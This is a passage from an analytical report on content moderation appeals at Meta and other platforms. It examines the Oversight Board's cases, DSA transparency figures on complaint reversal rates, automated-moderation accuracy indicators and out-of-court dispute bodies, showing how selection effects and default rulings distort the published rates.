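In the same August 2022 update, Meta wrote that it assessed reviewer accuracy "on the basis of takedowns and restorations". If Meta counts a removal as a mistake only when it later restores the post, this measure leaves out wrong removals that reviewers confirm on appeal, as Meta's restoration figures do. Meta was still developing its accuracy metrics and hoped to launch them by the end of 2023, so it may have changed the method since.

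### Meta's experiments on second review

After the wampum belt case, the Board asked Meta to study whether appeals would improve if it told reviewers that they were conducting a second review, or if it let users explain their posts. In January 2022, Meta replied with summaries of two experiments it had already run.

In June 2018, the company let people request a second appeal and add a comment in their own words. Reviewers knew that someone had already reviewed the post. They generally didn't find the comments useful, and only 2% of the information that users provided supported a reversal. In most comments, users disagreed with the rules or denied breaking them. Other comments were incomplete or just angry. Even when a comment was relevant, reviewers couldn't always check whether it was true.

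The 2% doesn't measure how many removals were wrong or how many reviewers reversed. For example, if 5% of removals were wrong and 40% of the users affected explained the mistake well, 2% of all comments would support a reversal. Comments would then be very valuable to users whose posts were wrongly removed, even though most reviewers would rarely see a useful one. The users who commented had presumably already lost a first appeal, so reviewers may have corrected the obvious mistakes by then.

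In December 2020, users could choose a reason from a menu, such as that Facebook had misunderstood the post's context or intent. They could also add an explanation in a text box. Meta concluded that this kind of context "could have an impact on enforcement outcomes", but its summary doesn't give the size of the effect or show whether decisions became more accurate. Reviewers who are more sympathetic to users will reverse more wrong removals, but possibly more correct ones too.

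Neither experiment isolates the effect of knowing that a user contests the decision. In 2018, reviewers knew about the earlier review and also read the user's comment, so Meta couldn't attribute a change in outcomes to either one. Meta doesn't mention in its summary of the 2020 experiment whether reviewers knew they were doing a second review, and any reason a user picks from the menu reveals the disagreement anyway.

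A reviewer who knows that the user has appealed might read more closely, or might assume that a colleague had good grounds for the removal. Meta withheld this information because it feared bias, but these experiments don't test whether that fear is justified. Meta could test this by giving the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and telling only one group that the user had appealed, without passing on any explanation. Experts would need to agree on the right answer for each post beforehand, so that Meta could count correct decisions and not just reversals.

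Meta planned further experiments with menus tailored to each type of violation and promised the Board more detailed results. In July 2023, the Board was still citing Meta's answer that it was exploring how best to give reviewers more information.

### Letting users explain their posts

The Board had first asked for this option in 2021, after Meta removed a comment with a meme that satirised contradictory claims about the Armenian genocide. It wanted users to be able to say in an appeal that their post fell under an exception to the hate speech rule.

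Meta hesitated because many users don't know the exceptions, so the option might mainly help those who do. It also feared that extra steps would discourage people from appealing. In November 2022, it was still working on designs (Meta, 2022). It launched a version for appeals under any rule on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, according to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025).

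Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals on the two platforms in February 2024. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024) reports that eight in ten of the people appealing provided context. Of those who did, one in five said they had wanted "to raise awareness" and one in three said the post was a joke. The Board describes the appeals as being about hate speech removals, but Meta's page doesn't limit its total to any rule. If the proportions apply to all 7.3 million, users claimed to be raising awareness in roughly 1.2 million appeals that month.

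Some of those claims were surely false or irrelevant, since anyone can pick an option from a menu, but the figures suggest that a very large number of users thought Meta had misunderstood them.

Meta's and the Board's accounts don't show whether the added context helped reviewers correct more mistakes. Turner wrote for Meta that it helps reviewers understand when an exception may apply, but gave no results. Meta's written assessment of the feature's impact gives the number of appeals but not how many succeeded, and the Board's summary covers only how people used the option.

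Meta could estimate the option's effect from its staggered launch, because Facebook users had it about three months before Instagram users did. If the share of successful appeals rose on Facebook during those months but not on Instagram, the option would be a likely cause. Meta would still have to check a sample of the reversals to make sure that reviewers weren't restoring real violations because users had learned which reason to pick.

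The rule on intent may limit how much the option helps. Reviewers can consider intent that is clear from the post itself, but an explanation in an appeal isn't part of the post. Turner's description implies that reviewers can use the explanation, at least to recognise that an exception might apply. It isn't clear what they should do when a post looks like a violation unless they take the explanation into account. Users can also give the explanation only on appeal, too late for the first reviewer to use it.

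### Consistency and speed

Meta defends these conditions by arguing that uniform rules limit personal bias and that if people spent more time on each post, they could review fewer posts. Both arguments have some force. If reviewers could interpret posts freely, a joke about a politician might stay up or come down depending on the reviewer's politics. The five moderators who reviewed the Arabic post about reclaimed slurs split three to two even under Meta's rules, and looser rules could make such disagreements more common.

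But consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct. The best evidence Meta has offered is an experiment it described in August 2022, after the Board asked whether a reviewer's location affects how accurately they judge hate speech and counter-speech. Meta had reviewers at five sites judge 20 samples of hate speech content from one of its busiest markets for it, and collected 3,000 responses. Accuracy varied by about 5% in either direction between sites, and Meta found no statistically significant difference.

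The experiment had many reviewers but only 20 posts. If one post had been counter-speech and every reviewer had wrongly removed it, all five sites would have scored five percentage points lower and would still have looked equally accurate. If reviewers at only one site had wrongly removed it, that site would have scored five points below the others, roughly the variation that Meta considered small. Meta's summary includes the differences between sites but not the accuracy of any site.

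Meta also didn't test the exceptions for condemnation, raising awareness and reclaimed slurs, although the Board had asked specifically about them. Meta again explained that reviewers don't record why they leave a post up. That makes a large study difficult, but it matters little for an experiment with 20 posts, because Meta's experts could have picked 20 examples of counter-speech by hand, starting with the posts Meta had restored after the Board selected them.

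The arithmetic behind the argument about speed is correct. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post can review 840 posts in seven hours. If recording a reason adds 10 seconds per post, the total falls by a quarter, to 630. The platform then has to hire more people, let the backlog grow or leave more decisions to software. Meta also worried that reviewers would categorise harmless posts inconsistently, which would make the data unreliable.

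However, Meta could find out why reviewers make mistakes by asking for reasons for only a sample of decisions. If the tool asked for one on a random 2% of posts, the same moderator would still decide about 834 a day. A thousand moderators would produce more than 16,000 explained decisions daily, and experts could check a small part of them for consistency. Meta considered letting reviewers tag posts that they left up as news reporting, so it apparently considered the extra work acceptable for at least some rules.

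Platforms can also give moderators extra time for the posts most likely to need it. Meta wrote in 2022 that it generally reviewed appeals in the order they arrived, but put appeals from people whose posts it had removed ahead of appeals from people who had reported someone else's post. Now that users can give a reason for their appeal, Meta could set aside more time for certain appeals. Another 30 seconds for each of the roughly 1.2 million monthly appeals that mention raising awareness would take about 10,000 hours a month, the work of around 60 full-time moderators. Meta would need more moderators than that if the appeals were spread across many languages or if more people picked that reason to get a longer review. The moderators would also need permission to act on what they noticed in the extra time.

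## Reading appeal reversal rates in transparency reports

Platforms publish more about the results of appeals than about how reviewers reach them. If a platform changes its first decision in 40% of the appeals it decides, its reviewers may overrule automated post removals at a different rate, because the 40% can include appeals about suspended accounts, spam, products for sale and posts that stayed online despite complaints. Software may also have decided some of the appeals.

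### What a complaints table contains

In DSA reports, appeals are called complaints. In the common template that platforms first used for the second half of 2025, a complaint can end with the original decision upheld, reversed or partly reversed, or without a decision, for instance because the user withdraws it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' first reports in this template. Only Pinterest reported any partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its outcomes.

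The reversal rate depends on whether partial reversals count and which complaints are in the denominator. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints. Users withdraw 100, and the platform upholds 600 of its decisions, fully reverses 290 and partly reverses 10. Of the 900 complaints decided, 32% led to a full reversal and 33% to a full or partial one. Dividing all 300 reversals by the 1,000 complaints received gives 30%.

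Reports also give a median time from complaint to decision. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a median of 0.9 hours for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at the post. For example, a complaint could spend 53 minutes in the queue and one minute under review.

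The short wait doesn't prove that software made the decisions either. The two platforms received about 19.4 million complaints about removed posts and terminated accounts in those six months, or 107,000 a day. If each complaint took 30 seconds, around 130 moderators working seven hours a day could decide them all.

### Meta's results by rule

Meta's reports for the first half of 2025 use an older format, but they list complaints separately for each rule. They give the numbers of complaints received and posts restored, but not the number of complaints decided. Meta warns that a restoration can follow a complaint from an earlier period, so restorations can exceed complaints. Dividing restorations by complaints therefore only approximates the reversal rate.

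| Rule | Share of Facebook removals made by software | Complaints, Facebook | Restored, Facebook | Complaints, Instagram | Restored, Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 55% | 364,143 | 59% |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 71% | 86,075 | 41% | 54,840 | 52% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 12% | 217,371 | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 17% | 140,573 | 21% |
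| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 16% | 107,074 | 19% |
| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 27% | 288,723 | 22% |
| All rules, including others | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% | 1,494,708 | 37% |

Facebook's overall rate of 35% is a poor guide to the rate for any particular rule. Users who complained about a nudity removal got the post back more than half the time, but only 12% of those who complained about a hateful conduct removal did. Wrongly removed counter-speech and reclaimed slurs are counted in the hateful conduct row. Across both platforms, about 357,000 complaints under that rule didn't lead to a restoration. Many of those removals were probably correct, but the table can't show how many were wrong.

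The rate is much higher for posts removed under the dangerous organisations rule, which was also used to remove the Taliban report. On appeal, Meta restored 41% of these posts on Facebook and 52% on Instagram. It doesn't say how many of the restored posts were news.

The gap between nudity and hateful conduct may exist because software removes most nudity by itself. An appeal may then be the first time a person sees the post, whereas a reviewer has already judged many of the hateful posts. The figures for violence and incitement count against this explanation. According to Meta, software made 61% of those removals on Instagram but 11% on Facebook, yet the restoration rates were almost the same. The gap may instead exist because it is easier to notice that a photo contains no nudity than that a threat is sarcastic.

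### The second half of 2025 across platforms

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaint figures that very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) reported in the common template. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%.

| Platform | Complaints | Fully or partly reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
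| Instagram (probable match) | 8,668,843 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Facebook (probable match) | 6,636,461 | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

These figures are second-hand, and matching Meta's totals to Facebook and Instagram required an inference. Instagram had more complaints than Facebook in the first half of 2025 and restored a larger share of posts and accounts, so the larger total with the higher rate is probably Instagram's. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, gives TikTok's total some independent support. It found that social media platforms received up to about 2.5 million complaints a month, and TikTok's total works out at 2.6 million.

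The reversal rate is a weaker measure of error than Maynard suggests in calling it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", because users choose which decisions to contest, and people whose posts clearly broke the rules have less reason to appeal. TikTok's worldwide figures show how much this matters. In the last quarter of 2025, it removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of the videos removed, about a tenth of the 46.2% rate for complaints in the EU. The two rates cover different regions and kinds of decision, but most of the gap probably comes from dividing by removals instead of complaints.

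YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers rarely change them, or that many users send hopeless complaints. Some evidence supports the last explanation. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube did so 1,516,915 times in six months, about once for every five complaints it received. But YouTube itself judged those complaints unfounded, and a platform that wrongly rejects appeals could also suspend people who keep appealing.

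Shopping services had the highest reversal rates. SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%. Without these three, the overall rate would fall from 39.1% to about 35%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose their outcomes, so the overall rate excludes them.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested since the Act took effect. This total also combines removals with decisions about accounts and reduced visibility. The Commission published it before the reports for the second half of 2025 were due, so it probably doesn't include Maynard's 45.3 million. The higher rate in the later period doesn't show that reviewers became more willing to correct mistakes,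 because the mix of services and complaints may have changed.

Meta has since reported on the first half of 2026. Its EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, according to Social Media Today. Meta was also giving more review work to language models during this period, so a change in its reversal rate between 2025 and 2026 wouldn't necessarily mean that human reviewers were judging posts differently.

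### Accounts, products and posts left up

In the first half of 2025, Instagram users contested 11.9 million account terminations and 1.5 million post removals. Only 217,371 of these complaints, or 1.6%, concerned hateful conduct. The combined reversal rate would therefore barely change if the rate for hateful conduct doubled or halved.

Most of the account complaints fell under a rule called "account integrity". Deciding whether an account is genuine is different from deciding whether a sentence is counter-speech, so a high reversal rate for accounts is little evidence that reviewers judge posts independently.

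A single product can also lower a platform's reversal rate. Users contested 141,491 removals from Facebook's Marketplace, where people sell things to each other, and got 8% of the listings back. The common template was meant to make such differences easier to see, but the Danish centre found that platforms still put many moderation decisions in a vague "other" category. That category held 91% of Snapchat's decisions, 70% of Facebook's and 49% of Instagram's.

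A complaint can also come from someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Reversing that decision means removing the post. Facebook received 1.9 million of these complaints about ordinary posts in the first half of 2025 and removed the post in 9.8% of cases. Combining them with complaints about removals would lower Facebook's reversal rate from 35% to 23%, even though reviewers' decisions would be the same.

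Meta and Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, list the two kinds separately. In Automattic's *Report Appeals*, 159 of 161 such complaints from the first half of 2025 were invalid. The company rejected the other two, so its reversal rate for these complaints was 0%, based on two decisions.

### Restorations for other reasons

A platform can restore a post without any appeal, as Meta did with some copies of the Colombian police cartoon. If a platform reports all restorations together, a mass correction like that one looks like many successful appeals.

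Meta's figures suggest that this may happen on a large scale. Meta publishes an automation overturn rate, the share of content removed by software that it later restores. For Facebook posts in the first half of 2025, the rate was at least 5.9% in every official EU language. Software removed 19.3 million posts there in that period, so a rate of 5.9% would mean 1.14 million restorations. But Facebook restored only 786,034 posts after complaints, including posts that human moderators had removed. Either Meta restored many posts without a complaint, or the rates by language leave out many posts, such as images without text and posts in non-EU languages.

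Rule changes have a similar effect. Snap's *Avrupa Birliği* (2026), the transparency page for Snapchat in the EU, explains that Snap can overturn a decision because it was wrong at the time or because the policy has changed since. In the second case, the original reviewer made no mistake. This matters for Meta's 2025 reports because the company changed its policies and its approach to moderation at the start of that year. Meta could have correctly removed a post in December 2024 and restored it on appeal in January because the rule was now looser.

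A software fault can produce thousands of successful appeals at once. Facebook restored 38,730 posts after 41,393 appeals against removals under its cybersecurity rule, a rate of 94%. The rate for the same rule on Instagram was 47%, and Meta doesn't explain the difference. A single fault on Facebook, such as a harmless web address on a list of dangerous ones, seems a more likely cause than nearly 39,000 unrelated mistakes by software or reviewers. Correcting it would take one decision, perhaps by an engineer, but would count as thousands of reversals.

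### Appeals that software decided

None of Meta's complaint tables has a column showing whether a person or software decided the appeal. If software rejects an appeal based on a classifier score, as happened with the al-Shifa video, the post stays down and the tables count the complaint the same way as one that a person reviewed and rejected.

Suppose users file 1,000 appeals. Software rejects 600 of them, and reviewers decide the other 400 and reverse 160. The published rate would be 16%, but the reviewers reversed 40% of the decisions they saw. The published rate can also be higher than the reviewers' rate. If software granted 300 appeals and reviewers reversed 35 of the remaining 700, the published rate would be 33.5% and the reviewers' rate 5%.

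People can also file notices of illegal content under a different article of the DSA. Meta says that it processes all of these notices "using manual review" and applies the original decision to duplicates. Meta doesn't say the same in its report about complaints over removals, although Article 20 rules out deciding those by software alone.

### Accuracy figures for automated systems

The DSA also requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. The indicators in the common template include accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct) and recall (the share of actual violations that the software found). The platforms calculate these figures themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues collected them for the second half of 2025.

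| Platform | Accuracy | Recall | Broken down by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 52% | Language (all 24 official EU languages) |
| Instagram | 100% | 73% | Language (all 24) |
| X | 98.8% | 98.7% | Language (7) |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 87% | Language (22), or country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 93.8% | Country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 95% | Country |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 0.15% | Country |
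| Pinterest | 92% | 93% | Neither |

LinkedIn's entry is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues describe its breakdown as being by language in one passage and by country in another.

Facebook's 100% accuracy figure is compatible with many mistakes, because most posts break no rule and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. It has missed 48 violations and wrongly removed 2 posts, yet 99.995% of its decisions were right. A user whose post was removed would learn more from the software's precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which was 96% on Facebook.

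Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its systems detected only 15 of every 10,000 violations. Its recall for ads was almost 100%, so YouTube may have counted something different from the other platforms.

A new definition may have changed TikTok's reported accuracy. In its report on the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy rate of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, accuracy in the second half was 91.8% and removals rose to about 112 million, a total that included comments for the first time. TikTok's moderation probably didn't get that much worse in a few months. The common template, the addition of comments or both could explain the change.

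Mobile Marketing Reads also relays that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". If TikTok counts a removal as accurate because a reviewer upheld it, every wrong removal that a reviewer upholds raises the figure.

Meta's automation overturn rate can fall because human reviewers miss more of the software's mistakes. Suppose software wrongly removes 100 posts out of 1,000 and the owners of 50 of them appeal. If reviewers recognise 80% of the appealed mistakes, Meta restores 40 posts and the overturn rate is 4%. If they recognise only 20%, it restores 10 and the rate is 1%. The software made the same mistakes in both cases, but worse human review makes its error rate look a quarter as high. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored" and calls the rate only a rough indicator of accuracy.

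Before Meta fully launches a new system, it records what the system would have done to current posts and has human reviewers assess the results. It also audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers. Random sampling avoids the skew caused by who chooses to appeal, but Meta's report doesn't include the audit results.

### Removals by machines and by people

Meta counts removals by software separately. On Facebook, software made 453,083 of the 923,388 removals for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025. The other 470,305 presumably include posts that software flagged and a reviewer removed, as well as posts that users reported. Any cases where a reviewer wrongly confirmed software's flag at first review would be among these. But Meta doesn't divide complaints even this way, so outsiders can't compare the reversal rates for removals by software and by people.

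The division between automated and non-automated decisions may not be reliable. Platforms must also send a short record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labelled none of their database records as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its records as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly acted on the same day users created the posts.

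Snapchat comes closer to separating appeals by origin. Snap's worldwide transparency report for the second half of 2025 distinguishes action taken after a user's report from action taken after automated detection. The report doesn't divide appeals this way, but for some rules almost all the action had one origin. Users' reports prompted 98% of the action on hate speech, and automated detection prompted 91% of the action on terrorism and violent extremism.

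Snap reinstated 51 of the 2,641 people (1.9%) who appealed after their accounts were locked for hate speech, and 21 of the 463 (4.5%) who appealed after locks for terrorism. The higher rate for terrorism might mean that reviewers are somewhat more willing to overrule software than to overrule a user's report. But 21 reinstatements are very few, the two rules differ in many other ways, and automation may also help process users' reports.

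The clearest separate figure for automated detection comes from Snap's EU page and covers images of child sexual abuse that its software found by scanning. In 2025, this scanning led to 61,774 enforcements. Users appealed against 12,246 of them, and Snap overturned 1,012 of those, or 8.26%. Part of the scanning compares images with known abuse material, which leaves much less room for interpretation than judging hate speech. The figures also don't show whether a person had confirmed the flag before the first decision.

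### Results by language

Meta reports its automation overturn rate by language, but does not break down complaints this way. In the first half of 2025, the rate for Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any language. This is possible because the overall rate covers everything software acted on, including more than 145 million terminated accounts, while the rates by language cover only posts.

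Differences in reversal rates between languages may not reflect how well reviewers understand each language. The rate for Italian was 23.1% on Facebook and 6.6% on Instagram, and for Spanish it was 20.6% and 6.1%. The two platforms share their moderators, so these gaps probably come from the software, the kinds of posts or how often people appeal.

A low reversal rate in a small language could mean that the software works well or that hardly any moderators can recognise its mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. With one Maltese speaker, Meta can't give a post in Maltese two independent reviews by people who can read it.

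Arabic doesn't appear in these figures because the DSA requires accuracy indicators only for official EU languages. A platform can therefore meet the requirement without reporting accuracy for the Arabic dialects that Meta's reviewers have struggled with.

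## What outside reviewers find in removals the platform upheld

To find the mistakes that a platform repeats on appeal, someone else has to review the removals it upheld. The Oversight Board does this for Meta, since users can reach it only after exhausting Meta's appeals process. The EU's out-of-court bodies review a more mixed set of cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, describe internal appeals, out-of-court bodies and courts as alternative routes, so some users may go to an outside body without appealing to the platform first.

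### When the Oversight Board asks Meta about a case

The Oversight Board's staff draw up a longlist of user appeals, and a committee of Board members cuts it to a shortlist. Meta's legal team then checks whether the law prevents the Board from hearing any of the shortlisted cases. The Board's *Q3 transparency report*, on July to September 2021, explains that this check isn't meant to reconsider whether a post broke the rules. In practice, Meta has reconsidered this, and has often decided that its original decision was wrong.

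The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* and *2022 Annual Report* (2023) give both the number of shortlisted cases and the number that Meta acknowledged getting wrong. The Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report* give only the number of summary decisions, which cover some of the cases in which Meta reversed itself.

| Period | Cases shortlisted | Cases Meta got wrong, by its own account | Share |
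| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 130 | 51 | 39% |
| 2022 | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 2023 | Not given | Not given (29 summary decisions) | Unknown |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given (31 summary decisions) | Unknown |

The Oversight Board doesn't pick its shortlists at random, so the rise from 39% to 64% doesn't show that Meta's moderation got worse, even though chance alone would be unlikely to explain such a rise in random samples. The Board may have become better at spotting mistakes, or Meta may have become quicker to admit them. The Board found the 2022 figure concerning, but noted that the sample was small and that it deliberately looks for difficult cases.

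In the first quarter of 2022, the Oversight Board shortlisted 20 of the roughly 480,000 cases it received from users. Its director, Thomas Hughes, said it looked for "emblematic" cases with "problematic elements", according to BBC News' *Meta board hears over a million appeals over removed posts*.

Some of the mistakes on the shortlist were not close calls, so Meta's reversals probably show more than that difficult cases can go either way. In two cases from the third quarter of 2021, Meta had removed a religious text about a Quranic verse as hate speech and a post about a news article on sexual assault in Romania as bullying. The Oversight Board's staff found nothing in either post that related to the rule it was removed under. Their reading is partly a guess, since Meta explained neither the removals nor the restorations. But if the staff were right, the users lost their appeals even though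 the mistakes took no special expertise to notice.

The summary decisions can't extend the table beyond 2022, because calculating a rate requires the number of cases Meta looked at as well as the number it reversed. They also raise the Board's overturn rate. In 2023, the Board overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its 53 decisions, but 29 of those were summary decisions in cases where Meta had already reversed itself. Without them, the Board overturned Meta in roughly 19 of 24 decisions, or 79%.

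### Separating removals from posts left up

In some of its reversals, Meta takes down a post or comment it had originally left up, rather than restoring one it had wrongly removed. The Oversight Board describes one such case, involving a comment about Romani people, in a 2025 summary decision.

Removals are easiest to separate from other cases in the earliest figures. Users couldn't ask the Board to have someone else's post removed until mid-April 2021, according to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, so the user appeals shortlisted before then must have concerned removals. Meta found that it had been wrong in a third of the cases shortlisted in the last quarter of 2020 and in 44% of those from the first quarter of 2021.

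In the third quarter of 2021, Meta reversed 13 of 28 shortlisted decisions, or 46%, and all 13 were removals. The Oversight Board doesn't say how many of the 28 were removals, but 30 of the 50 cases on the longlist were. If the shortlist had the same mix, about 17 of its cases were removals and Meta reversed roughly three quarters of them. With so few cases, a few different choices by the committee would have changed the result considerably.

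There is no such breakdown of the 32 reversals for 2022. Users wanted their own content restored in 92% of that year's appeals, but removals probably made up a smaller share of the shortlist. Posts left up accounted for 40% of longlisted cases in the third quarter of 2021, but only about 6% of user appeals from the second quarter of that year onwards.

These figures don't show whether software flagged the posts or whether a person rejected the appeals. Each reversed removal is a mistake that Meta's appeals process failed to correct, but only some will be cases where a human moderator confirmed a wrong automated removal.

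### What Appeals Centre Europe found

The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible for review. The Centre could see the content in 2,907 of the disputes it decided, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Most of these disputes were about posts that platforms had left up.

| What the user challenged | Decisions made after seeing the content | Centre disagreed with the platform |
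| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought nearly half of the decided disputes over posts left up, and they won 68% of them. Their choice of posts therefore strongly affected the overall 59%. The 52% is the relevant figure for wrong removals.

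This rate was similar across platforms, at 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. It varied more between rules. The Centre disagreed with 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods and services, 22 of 36 (61%) for dangerous organisations, 111 of 229 (48%) for nudity, and 35 of 77 (45%) for hate speech. It agreed with all 12 removals for misinformation.

The results for nudity and hate speech are surprisingly close, given that Facebook restored 55% of contested nudity removals but only 12% of those for hateful conduct. The Centre agreed with only slightly more than half of the hate speech removals, fewer than might be expected if Meta's low restoration rate meant that nearly all the remaining removals were correct. But 77 disputes from several platforms are weak evidence, and users who had posted obvious hate speech may rarely have taken their complaints to the Centre.

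In a case similar to that of the Brazilian breast cancer post, a user in Poland challenged Facebook's removal of a picture of someone checking themselves for testicular cancer. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* says the picture should have been allowed because Meta's nudity rule has an exception for self-examination. Like the Board's shortlist, the Centre's account doesn't show what part human moderators played in the removal.

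### How default rulings inflate the rate

When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default ruling in the user's favour without judging the post. This puts some pressure on platforms to cooperate.

Default rulings made up about two thirds of the Centre's nearly 1,800 decisions on removals, compared with about a third of its decisions on posts left up. The Centre can follow the user's link to a post that is still online, but it normally depends on the platform to provide a removed one.

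An example based on those numbers, rounded, shows how much defaults can inflate a headline rate. Suppose the Centre decides 1,800 disputes over removed posts and would disagree with the platform in 52% of them if it could see every post. The table shows the headline rate when different numbers of posts are missing.

| Posts the platform doesn't send | Default wins for users | Wins after the Centre sees the post | All wins, as a share of 1,800 |
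| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 936 | 52% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 312 | 84% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 156 | 92% |

The middle row is close to what happened. The platforms' moderation is equally accurate in all three rows, yet the share of disputes that users win rises from 52% to 92% as the platforms send fewer posts.

Leaving out the defaults avoids this problem but creates another, because the missing posts may differ from the ones that platforms send. A platform might have trouble finding posts removed by a particular system, or might put more effort into disputes it expects to win. In the middle row, the Centre found fault with 312 of the removals it could review. The platforms were therefore wrong in somewhere between 17% of the 1,800 disputes, if they were right to remove all the missing posts, and 84%, if they were right to remove none of them. The 52% is a reasonable estimate for all the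 disputes only if the missing posts resemble the others.

Default decisions also inflate the share of rulings against the platform in the Centre's first report. Of 1,565 decisions, 77% went against the platform, but this includes the 52% that were defaults. After review, the Centre ruled against the platform in 25% of all decisions and in its favour in 23%, so it disagreed with the platform in about 52% of the cases where it saw the content. It made more than half of all the decisions in August 2025, when it started issuing default rulings.

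In the second report, 88% of decisions went against the platform, compared with 77% in the first, counted the same way. The rise is weak evidence about moderation, because by then the Centre was issuing thousands of default rulings on suspended accounts. The two periods also overlap by five months, so the reports aren't independent samples.

### Other out-of-court bodies

User Rights, a Berlin organisation that also rules on social media disputes, reports higher rates than Appeals Centre Europe. Eder and colleagues present its 2025 figures, in which it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. These figures don't separate removed posts from other disputes, so the 72.1% isn't directly comparable with the Centre's 52%.

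Missing content also affects decisions by User Rights. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor.

Before it rules, User Rights also sends the platform the user's explanation and lets it reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. Like Meta's reversals of shortlisted cases, these corrections are better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's disagreement. The share ranged from around 2% at one platform to more than half at another, which could reflect how willing each platform is to reconsider as much as how often it was wrong. If platforms correct the obvious mistakes early, the remaining cases will be harder to judge, and User Rights will probably overturn fewer of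 them.

Other bodies provide less data to compare. CEAH recorded early corrections in 16 of 165 concluded proceedings, or 10%. Hungary's OPVT most often recommended restoring the content or account, or lifting the restriction. RTR-GmbH doesn't report how many final decisions it made. It said a complicated registration process with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases.

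Eder and colleagues' main conclusion, that outside review corrects a substantial share of platform decisions, supports their employers' work. Two of the five work for User Rights, and the others work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. But they acknowledge the limits of outside review, and much of their article concerns missing information and poor cooperation.

These rulings aren't binding, so a platform's response gives some idea of whether it accepts that it was wrong. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of its cases, a figure that includes cases where User Rights had agreed with TikTok. For Meta's platforms, the figure was around 13%. Meta may have disagreed with many of the rulings or ignored them, particularly if they were defaults. Either way, the rulings don't show that Meta has admitted mistakes.

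### Why these are not error rates for all upheld removals

As with internal appeals, users with a weak case are less likely to persist, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often platforms are mistaken when they uphold a removal.

Even a modest error rate can produce a result like the Centre's. Suppose a platform upholds 100,000 removals, of which 5,000 are wrong. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed go to an outside body, it receives 500 justified disputes. If 0.5% of the other 95,000 users do the same, it receives 475 unjustified ones. Reviewers who saw every disputed post and made no mistakes would overturn 51% of the disputed removals, although only 5% of all upheld removals were wrong.

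This effect could be large in Appeals Centre Europe's caseload. The Centre examined nearly 600 removed posts from several platforms in a year, whereas roughly 2.4 million complaints about removed Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU ended without a restoration in the first half of 2025. The people who brought those 600 disputes had to know that the Centre existed, and so few people did that the Centre called out-of-court bodies "Europe's best-kept secret".

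The review bodies also limit which removals they examine. The Oversight Board chooses cases from a shortlist, while Appeals Centre Europe accepts any dispute within its scope. That scope excludes copyright, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, and users must fill in the centre's forms in one of seven languages. The error rate in the excluded areas could be higher or lower than among the removals the centre reviews.

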